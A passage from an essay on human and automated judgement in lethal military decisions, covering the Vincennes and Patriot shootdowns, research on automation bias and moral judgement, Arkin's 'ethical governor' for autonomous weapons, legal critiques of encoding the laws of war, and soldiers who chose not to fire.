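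The displays made all these errors easier. The large screens could not show current altitude, and the consoles showed it only as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, Ding (2024) prefers later research that blames overload and awkward displays rather than a shared delusion. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis at its manufacturer RCA in the 1970s, told Ding that he had pressed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that space was short, that operators already had too much to read, and that the radar might not measure the change accurately. Ding's larger point is that the Navy's development process included few people who had used such equipment in combat.

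These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how far the false report influenced Rogers. General George Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

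### What Rogers had reason to believe

Like Petrov, Rogers had to judge how likely an attack was before he looked at the radar. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while Fogarty's report lists only eight F-14 patrols from there in the whole preceding week, so on an ordinary morning an aircraft taking off was much more likely to be an airliner. But intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April, and Rogers was in a gunfight. These facts made a fighter more likely, though it is hard to say by how much.

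Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was no threat, after seeing that it was climbing steadily and showed no sign of a fighter's electronics. Two of his men had identified it as a flight carrying pilgrims. According to Cox, Carlson did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture. The Aegis system's radar data were accurate, but Carlson's trust in the system kept him from correcting the crew who were misreading them.

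Rogers had less than four minutes to decide what to do after he learned of the aircraft, but much longer to decide whether to chase the gunboats. Cox reports that Rogers took his ship into Iranian waters against standing orders. A machine that replaced him only for the last four minutes would have started from the situation he had created.

Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended no discipline because he thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. The public had at first heard a version close to the crew's mistaken one. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor.

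### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, it fires unless somebody stops it. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen.

The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this to the Patriot software's classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado could meet them. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also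 lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and "trust the Patriot system", and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The British board thought that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, emphasises the failed transponder and adds that the crew had followed existing rules. The two accounts are compatible, because the rules allowed the crew to fire on a classification that the software made too readily.

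Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that a person could recheck a target before the system fired. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of this second shootdown disagree. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, the command centre agreed, and seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and assessed both incidents for the Army, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In his account, electromagnetic interference had produced a track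 where there was no missile. The officer in charge ordered launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one of them fired at once. The Patriot missile searched for its target near the end of its flight, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

If Hawley is right, nobody at the command centre deliberately chose to fire. The safeguard introduced after the Tornado's loss depended on the officer remembering, under stress, what "ready" meant in that mode. The agreement between the batteries may also have been weak evidence, because two radars disturbed by the same interference are not independent sources, just as thirty checks of one satellite's data were not in 1983.

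Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naively and training crews in "rote drills". He had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. Ding adds that exercises had already shown that the Patriot was poor at identifying friendly aircraft, and that a Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" in 2005 that nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley's description of the operator's job applies well beyond the Patriot. People are bad at watching a machine for hours while nothing happens and then taking over within a minute, so a poorly trained crew leaves the machine in control regardless of the regulations.

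Holding fire carries risks too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission. He attributes the fact that no more missiles came after the order to luck. During the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in a Patriot's software caused it to miss a missile aimed at a barracks in Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died.

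### Deferring to the machine and overriding it

| Case | Was the machine right? | Did the people follow it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | No | No | He reported a false alarm, and no attack came |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes about altitude, but it did not identify the type of aircraft | No | 290 people died |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No | Yes | Two people died |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | No | Yes, though perhaps without meaning to fire | One person died |

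Neither always following the machine nor always overriding it is a safe general rule. Following it would have helped on the Vincennes but failed in the other cases, while overriding it would have saved the three airmen but also let real missiles through. The table cannot show which rule fails more often because it leaves out cases in which the machine was right and its crew followed it, which rarely lead to an inquiry.

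Experiments can measure deference more directly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, although their other instruments showed the error. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

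### Moral judgement under time pressure

The crews on the Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries mainly got facts wrong. Psychologists have studied whether haste also changes people's moral judgement when the facts are given. They mostly use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by killing one, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five. Agreeing to kill counts as the utilitarian answer because it leads to fewer deaths. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, refusal comes from a quick emotional reaction and the utilitarian answer from slower, controlled thought. If he is right, time pressure should make people less utilitarian.

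*Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2008) tested the theory on 82 students. In one condition, participants had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers while they read and answered the dilemmas. This distraction slowed their utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second, but it did not slow their other answers or change how often they gave utilitarian ones. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people reach such judgements, but it does not show that distraction changes them.

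In one of two small experiments in *Time and Moral Judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011), some participants had to respond to moral dilemmas within eight seconds, while others had three minutes. Those in a hurry gave fewer utilitarian answers, but only in dilemmas where the harm was direct and the conflict strong.

Larger studies have not supported this. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016) tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each answered four trolley-type dilemmas and made four decisions about giving money to charity, some under time pressure or with a distracting memory task. Neither the time pressure nor the memory task detectably changed moral judgements or giving. *The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) asked people for a quick answer while distracted by a second task, and then for a considered one. Most of those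 who ended with a utilitarian answer had already given it the first time, which is hard to explain if people reach such answers by slowly correcting an emotional impulse.

A meta-analysis by Rehren (2024), *The Effect of Cognitive Load, Ego Depletion, Induction and Time Restriction on Moral Judgments About Sacrificial Dilemmas*, combined 68 results from about 14,000 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant, even for the dilemmas best suited to his theory. Time pressure might still matter for some people or some dilemmas, but nobody has established a general effect.

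These results are weak evidence about combat. The participants were safe and read that five people would certainly die unless they acted, whereas Rogers did not know what was approaching and thought that he and his crew might be killed. The experiments also measure only whether hurried answers differ from slow ones, not whether either is correct, and philosophers still disagree about the trolley cases after decades of thought.

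### How experienced commanders decide

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions outside the laboratory, doubts that experts under pressure weigh options. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. He reports in *A Recognition-Primed Decision (RPD) Model of Rapid Decision Making* (1993) that the commanders compared alternatives at fewer than 12% of 156 decision points. At more than 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of a typical response. When they had doubts, they imagined carrying out the response and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

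Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a naval case that ended well. During the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact that could have been a returning American aircraft. He felt almost at once that it was an Iraqi missile, had it shot down, and was right. Afterwards he could not give a reason that the recordings supported. Klein infers that the missile flew lower than the aircraft usually did, so the radar picked it up later and farther from the coast, and that Riley sensed this difference but could not identify it.

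Riley's judgement was fast and accurate, but nobody could have checked it beforehand. The Vincennes crew also relied on a pattern, mistakenly identifying the aircraft as a fighter coming to support gunboats. Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get feedback on their judgements. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. An air-defence crew may spend years without facing a real attack, and exercises teach it only the patterns their designers thought to include.

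The loss of Flight 655 led the US Navy to start a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) reported related interviews with officers on Aegis ships. The findings fitted Klein's model, as the officers spent most of their effort working out what was happening and seldom compared courses of action. TADMUS researchers therefore designed displays that gathered the evidence for and against a contact being hostile, and trained teams to share information and correct one another. In an early trial, officers using the new display identified more of the critical contacts early, needed less discussion to clarify the situation, and took more defensive action against imminent threats.

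The TADMUS results are good evidence that better displays help people grasp the facts sooner, but weaker evidence about restraint, since more defensive action is an improvement only when the threat is real. TADMUS also did not address how certain a captain should be before firing at an aircraft that may be carrying passengers.

### What a machine could copy

To train a machine on human decisions, a designer would have to mark each one as right or wrong, and Rogers's decision shows how hard that is. Fogarty called it prudent, given what Rogers's crew had told him, while Carlson judged the same aircraft harmless. If decisions are marked by what the commander reasonably believed, the machine may learn that firing on a climbing airliner was acceptable, but if they are marked by outcome, it may learn to treat lucky guesses as good judgement. A machine trained simply to predict what crews do would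 also learn their readiness to trust a label such as "F-14".

The designer could instead ask experienced officers to judge the same cases without time pressure. That would remove panic and many factual mistakes, but the officers might still disagree about how much danger sailors should accept to spare an aircraft that is probably civilian. The rules in force in 1988 made defending the ship the captain's primary responsibility. Someone who believes soldiers should bear more risk than passengers would set a higher threshold for firing.

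Supporters of automation can fairly reply that a machine need not imitate human judgement. A few lines of code, unaffected by fear, could have compared successive altitudes and shown that Flight 655 was climbing. Crowe recommended examining a display that did this, and such a display might have saved 290 people. But it would not have settled whether Rogers could fire on a climbing aircraft that did not answer, and Crowe thought that such an aircraft could still attack. Neither the inquiries nor the experiments provide an agreed human answer that programmers could copy.

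## The ethical governor: programming the laws of war into a weapon

When there is no agreed human answer to copy, programmers can start from the written law. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried this between 2006 and 2009 by designing an "ethical governor", a program that checks each of a robot's planned attacks against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that fail. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the U.S. Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, but it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense would use the result.

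### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin writes that he is convinced robots can behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfectly ethical. If robots did behave better, fewer civilians would die, and he thinks that goal is worth pursuing even if the machines still made mistakes.

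His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because hesitating could get him killed. A robot is expendable, so its designers can make it wait until there is no doubt. William Fleischman, a computer scientist who opposes such weapons, grants this advantage in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*. A robot that enters a building, he writes, can hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, while a soldier has a fraction of a second to tell enemies from residents.

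Arkin also argues that a robot would feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Better sensors and faster processing would let it combine more information than a person could. It could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the distortion that Fogarty suggested as a cause of the false reports on the Vincennes. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also record and report their offences, and Arkin thinks its presence alone might restrain them.

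The argument from self-sacrifice holds only when the robot is the one in danger. A machine in Captain Rogers's place would still have had a crew to protect. Holding fire does little harm when an unmanned vehicle meets a stranger on an empty road, but it can get many people killed when the machine is guarding a barracks.

### The survey of American troops in Iraq

As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin cites the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), the first of the Army's mental health surveys in Iraq to ask about battlefield ethics. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Sun Journal. About 10% said that they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property without need. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save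 a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin lists these figures among others:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
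| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Other published figures from the survey are lower than Arkin's. His numbers imply that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person, while *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44%. For damage to property, Arkin gives 43% and the paper gives 31%. Arkin's figures are higher by a similar amount in both cases, 11 and 12 percentage points, so the two sets of figures probably come from different ways of counting the answers, perhaps different treatment of soldiers who skipped a question.

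The Army's acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, warned against reading too much into the answers. She said that anger was normal in troops who had seen friends killed, and that good leadership kept them from acting on it (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). She was right that attitudes are different from acts, but the 10% who admitted mistreating people or property were reporting their own actions.

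The survey has a different weakness for Arkin's purpose. He needs to compare the error rates of soldiers and robots, but the survey supplies only part of the rate for soldiers. It covers cruelty and attitudes, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person by honest mistake. A robot has no motive to kick a prisoner or rob a shopkeeper, but it could still kill more civilians than soldiers do if it mistook them for fighters more often, and Arkin had no measured rate of such mistakes by robots.

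Soldiers can also improve. After a second survey in 2007 found much the same misconduct, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training in which leaders discussed short film clips with their own troops for 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues compared random samples of soldiers from one brigade before and after the training. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, so some of the change may have come from easier conditions, or from soldiers' reluctance to admit offences soon after a lesson about them. Even so, such brief training may have raised the standard that a robot would have to beat.

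One of the study's findings supports Arkin. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. But when Warner and colleagues controlled for combat experience, post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted misconduct, and the frequency and intensity of combat predicted it best. If combat itself wears down soldiers' restraint, screening out unstable recruits will not solve the problem, and a machine unaffected by combat has an advantage.

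In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) summarises his project's online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Two-thirds of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The sample does not represent the public, because the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. If anything, such a group would probably be lenient towards robots.

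### How the governor checks an attack

The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engines, a device that kept the engine within safe limits. Arkin's program sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. He set out the design in a 2007 technical report and in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), and his laboratory built a prototype that works in these steps:

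1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The design gives each identification a certainty score, and a target counts as identified only if its score passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
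3. The governor checks the prohibitions. Those from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement apply only to the current mission. If a single prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. The governor looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If nothing in the rules of engagement requires the attack, the governor blocks it.
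5. The governor searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm within an allowed limit. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule was responsible, and the robot goes on with its mission.

The third and fourth steps form one logical condition. Let P₁ to Pₙ stand for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ for the obligations, each of them true or false of the proposed attack. The attack goes forward to the weapon search only if

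(not P₁ and not P₂ … and not Pₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₘ).

If no obligation is active, the second bracket is false and the robot never fires. This makes the governor stricter than the law, which lets a soldier shoot an enemy combatant without being ordered to. The robot may shoot only if its rules require it.

In the weapon search, the program starts with the most effective weapon available. It tries the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is too great, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. A table sets the harm limit according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the program accepts no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. The team described these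 values as purely hypothetical.

### Guilt and the operator's override

Arkin's design also includes a part that reacts when an attack goes wrong. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) use simulated guilt to change a robot's behaviour while it is operating. According to a *New York Times* account that Barker relays in *Robotic Guilt*, the program compares a weapon's predicted destruction with the actual destruction. If the prediction was damage to one wall and the weapon flattened three houses, a number representing guilt goes up. Once that number passes a threshold, the robot stops using the weapon.

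This is a sensible safeguard against a faulty damage estimate, but it can work only after the first disaster. Comparing expected with actual destruction would also miss some of the worst errors. If a robot mistook wedding guests for fighters and killed as many people as it had predicted, the two would match and the number would not rise.

The remaining part, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), is a program that advises operators of their ethical responsibilities before a mission. The governor blocks any attack unless somebody has assumed responsibility for it. Operators can override the governor by switching constraints on or off, and Arkin planned an interface that would require them to accept responsibility for doing so.

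Operators need some way to override the governor because it may be wrong. But an override gives the final decision back to the people whose failings were the reason for building the governor. Arkin cites the Army survey's finding that losing a team member was associated with more ethical violations, and an operator who has just lost a friend may be the one most tempted to switch a rule off. However, 59% of respondents to his opinion survey thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical.

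Recording who accepted responsibility helps meet the requirement that someone be answerable, since a court or a bereaved family would at least have a name. It is less clear that this person deserves the blame if the robot later misidentifies someone in a way no operator could have foreseen. The operator would have agreed to answer for a mistake they had no power to prevent.

### What the simulations tested

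Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that patrolled two kill zones with missiles and guided bombs. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so that any restraint would have to come from the governor.

In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified them as identified enemies inside a kill zone, but it blocked the attack because the team had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks, and a prohibition protected the area around them. Most people would probably approve, though many would be thinking of the mourners rather than the landmark. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, this prohibition would not have stopped the attack.

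The other scenario placed an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole, and an order to engage convoys supplied the obligation to attack. The governor then searched for a place to drop a 500-pound bomb. It rejected positions that would have damaged the hospital or the flats and found one that spared both, although anyone in the taxi might die. Its rules allowed that risk because the team had rated the convoy important enough to permit a little collateral damage. The team gave it a 2 on the five-point scale, but called its importance "moderate" in one place and "relatively low" in another. Officers in a real campaign will find it no easier to decide how much a target matters than the people who invented this one did.

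These demonstrations show that the logic works. An engineer could go further and prove that the program never releases an attack while one of its prohibitions reads "true". That would be an achievement, because nobody can prove anything similar about a soldier. But the proof would cover only how the program acts on its statements, such as "this is a hospital", and not whether those statements are true.

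The simulation did not test that second link. The team stated its assumption that machines would one day identify targets accurately and with a reliable measure of certainty. No real sensor had to pick out a fighter through dust and smoke, and no enemy tried to deceive the program. The team also invented the figures for the weapons' effectiveness, which were 90% for the bomb against a small convoy and 20% for a missile.

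The governor therefore adds little protection if it relies on the same faulty identification as the control software. In the British Tornado case, a governor using the Patriot's classification would have treated the aircraft as an enemy missile and defending the battery as an obligation. Arkin's design allows outside intelligence to correct the robot's own sensor data, which could have helped, but his team had not yet chosen a method for combining the two.

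### The number that the law does not supply

The weapon search looks like an engineering problem, and an invented example shows where the moral judgement enters. Suppose that a robot has three weapons for the same target:

- Weapon A destroys the target with probability 0.9 and is expected to kill 4 civilians.
- Weapon B destroys it with probability 0.7 and is expected to kill 1.
- Weapon C destroys it with probability 0.4 and is expected to kill nobody.

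A programmer might tell the machine to choose the weapon that kills the fewest civilians among those with a high enough chance of success. The program picks A if the required chance is 0.8, B if it is 0.6, and C if it is 0.3, even though the facts and the rest of the code are the same. The law forbids "excessive" harm but does not set the required chance, so whoever enters that number decides whether four people may die.

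Changing the method does not remove the problem. Arkin's prototype works the other way round, by fixing a limit on harm and taking the most effective weapon within it. A third method would put a value on the target in civilian lives. If destroying it is worth V lives, A scores 0.9V − 4, B scores 0.7V − 1 and C scores 0.4V, and the program picks the highest score. Each method needs a number from outside:

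| Method | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths, given a required chance of success | above 0.7, up to 0.9 | above 0.4, up to 0.7 | 0.4 or less |
| Most effective weapon, given a limit on expected deaths | limit of 4 or more | limit from 1 to just under 4 | limit below 1 |
| Highest score, given a value for the target in civilian lives | above 15 | about 3.3 to 15 | below about 3.3 |

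Arkin could answer that soldiers make the same trade without ever stating it, whereas a number in a program is visible. Lawyers can dispute it before the war, the government can be made to defend it, and every robot will apply it the same way whether or not its unit lost someone that morning. This is a strong defense of requiring a stated standard, but it does not show that the number is right.

The certainty threshold for identifying a target raises the same issue. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the machine's scores are accurate. Of every hundred people the machine scores at exactly 0.9 and shoots, ten will be civilians. A threshold of 0.99 would reduce that to one in a hundred, but more fighters would escape, and some of them would go on to kill. The treaty rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt does not specify how much doubt is enough.

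### Words that a program cannot look up

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the United States Military Academy at West Point, identifies three difficulties a machine would have in obeying the law. He leaves aside whether obeying the law is enough for acting well.

One of them, which he calls semantic variation, is that the law uses ordinary words whose meaning depends on the context and the speaker. His example is the duty in Additional Protocol I to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses at sea and in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing. Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms, which differ between communities. A programmer who looks up "reasonable" will find it defined with other words whose meaning also varies.

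The word "feasible" causes a similar problem. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. Arkin suggests that a robot too uncertain to fire could manoeuvre to get a better view, but somebody has to decide when it has looked long enough. A second pass over a suspicious lorry might take two minutes, but ten passes might take twenty, and by then the lorry may have reached a village. How many passes are feasible depends on what else the aircraft could be doing and how much harm the lorry could do, so the programmer has to make value judgements to write a rule that seems to be only about checking.

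Laws are not all the same kind of rule, a difficulty Schieman calls heterogeneity. Some are as specific as a computer instruction, which says exactly what to do under an exact condition. Others are closer to "treat people with respect", which implies countless specific duties without listing them. Some require an action, while others only permit it. People move between these kinds of rule without noticing, but a programmer has to represent each one explicitly. Arkin's prototype handles prohibitions and obligations well because a programmer has already turned them into specific conditions, for example by translating "respect cultural property" into a list that includes cemeteries.

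### Rules that depend on other rules

Schieman's remaining difficulty, global reasoning, is that a lawyer rarely applies one rule by itself. His example is the 1907 Hague Regulations, which forbid killing an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers have long taken this to prohibit assassination and offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", which a reader would not guess from that sentence alone. The meaning comes from later manuals and custom, and it can change.

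One of the prohibitions in Arkin's demonstration, that civilian hospitals may in no circumstances be the object of attack, has the same feature. Its wording comes from the Fourth Geneva Convention. Under the convention's next article, however, a hospital can lose this protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts, but only after a warning that, in appropriate cases, allows a reasonable time to comply. A robot programmed with only the prohibition would be more protective than the law. Few people would object to that unless gunmen on a hospital roof were shooting at refugees. To apply the exception as well, the robot would have to judge what counts as a harmful act and how long a warning is reasonable.

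Arkin's design settles many conflicts between rules because prohibitions always outrank obligations. Two prohibitions can never conflict, since the robot can satisfy both by holding fire. This approach is right whenever doing nothing is safe, but less clearly right when the robot is protecting people, because a mistaken prohibition can also get people killed.

Schieman describes a harder conflict from recent wars. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed troops to fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because such vehicles also collected weapons and intelligence. Firing on them could be legally justified because they lacked the emblem, but it worked against the emblem's purpose. A program that checked for the emblem would find no prohibition,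 and it could not detect the problem without also representing the prohibition's purpose.

### Facts that no sensor reports

Even a complete set of precise rules needs correct facts, and some of the facts that matter most in war are about what people intend. The governor's algorithm includes a line for enemies who have surrendered or been wounded, which changes their status to noncombatant and calls for friendly forces to take them prisoner. That is the correct legal response, but the line includes no method for determining whether a person has surrendered.

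A camera can detect raised hands but may not be able to tell whether a man has raised them to surrender, to signal to a friend or to lure the robot closer, and a man with a shattered arm can't raise both. Intent is just as hard to observe when a civilian may be taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone digging beside a road at night could be planting a bomb or repairing an irrigation channel. Soldiers also get such cases wrong, but they can sometimes use knowledge that a robot would have to be given, for instance that farmers in the district water their fields after dark because the electricity comes on then.

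Arkin acknowledges this problem. His list of "daunting problems" includes telling combatants from noncombatants, turning treaties into a form that machines can use, guaranteeing that behaviour stays within ethical limits, and making responsibility clear. He wrote that it was too early to say whether the project would succeed. Better sensors will help with some of these facts, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle or a spade, but they will help less with why he is carrying it.

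### Obeying the law without representing it

Schieman considers an objection to his own argument that has become more important since Arkin's project. The objection is that a weapon may not need to understand and apply the law, because civilians would be just as safe if it behaved as the law requires. A machine could learn such behaviour from examples, by the bottom-up approach.

He has some sympathy with this, but he doubts that anyone could know what the machine had learned. Training on lawful attacks would not teach it that deliberately attacking civilians is always forbidden. At best it would learn a similar rule, perhaps not to attack civilians in situations like those in the examples. The two rules produce the same behaviour until an unusual case arrives, and engineers may discover the difference only then.

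Schieman's further claim, that trained systems cope badly with cases unlike their training data, has held up less well. He allowed that larger language models might develop new abilities, and they have become much better at applying written rules to unfamiliar descriptions. A designer today could give such a model the text of the conventions and have it pass its conclusions to a governor like Arkin's. That would ease the problem of vocabulary, because the model would at least have been trained on examples of how lawyers use "reasonable". But it would give up the main advantage of Arkin's approach, that someone can inspect the rule that led to a decision.

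### Where the approach succeeds

In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that the logic in his system does not have to be deep, because the rules are explicit in many cases. He has described his aim as "bounded morality", which suggests a machine that reasons correctly within a limited kind of mission. This limited aim is a better answer to the critics than a general claim about robots and soldiers.

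Fleischman concludes that an ethical governor is impossible. He draws on Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argue that a formal system covering all of moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and fact. They add that important parts of ethical reasoning may still be formalised in a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat changes too quickly to count as such a context. This is persuasive for a street battle, but he does not show that it is true of all combat, and Arkin needs the governor to work only where combat changes slowly enough.

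A missile flying towards a warship in open sea is such a context. Nobody is aboard the missile to surrender, and its owner's intentions are clear. If no civilians are near, none of the weapons in the example above would be expected to kill any, so the program could choose the most effective one without anyone having to define "excessive". The decision may have to be made within seconds, which favours the machine. In these conditions a simple set of rules can meet the legal standard, and a human crew might well do worse.

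Enemy warships are almost as clearly targets, but they carry people. The crew may surrender or take to the lifeboats, and a weapon attacking the ship would have to recognise that or leave it to someone who could.

Even a setting at sea can be complicated. Flight 655 was over water when the Vincennes shot it down, in a corridor that airliners used every day. Restricting a weapon to a narrow setting works if nothing harmless there can match the description of a target. People have to establish this before they switch the weapon on, but conditions can change while it is running, for instance if an airliner takes off late, as Flight 655 did by 27 minutes.

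## Lawful but wrong: soldiers who held fire

Arkin designed his governor to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks. Soldiers sometimes also refuse to make lawful attacks because they think shooting would be wrong. Such refusals are one reason some philosophers doubt that a machine could ever make moral judgements. Others think a machine should not decide to kill even if it could judge well.

### The girl with the radio

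Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes about military technology, describes a case in *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was hiding on a mountainside in Afghanistan when nearby villagers noticed it. A girl of five or six came up the slope with two goats and walked slowly around the soldiers, glancing at them often. They suspected that she was scouting for the Taliban. They also heard chirping, which they thought was her whistling to the goats but later realised was a radio. After the girl left, Taliban fighters soon arrived, and the team opened fire on the fighters.

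When the soldiers later discussed what to do if this happened again, nobody suggested shooting the child. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it, because a scout who reports an enemy's position takes part in the fighting and the law sets no minimum age for that. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would therefore have killed her.

Lawyers could dispute that shooting the girl would have been lawful. While she was circling the soldiers, they only had a suspicion, and the law treats a person as a civilian when there is doubt. But a machine with a radio receiver might have confirmed the suspicion within seconds. Better sensors would then have put her in more danger, unless the machine had a reason beyond the law to spare her.

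### Walzer's naked soldiers

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected older cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), under the heading "Naked Soldiers". During the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier bathing behind enemy lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot an enemy soldier who ran past holding up his trousers with both hands, because a man in that position was visibly "a fellow-creature". The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an unsuspecting Austrian in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu had led attacks on many men at once, but he felt that shooting this one man would be murder. He and the corporal with him both refused to fire.

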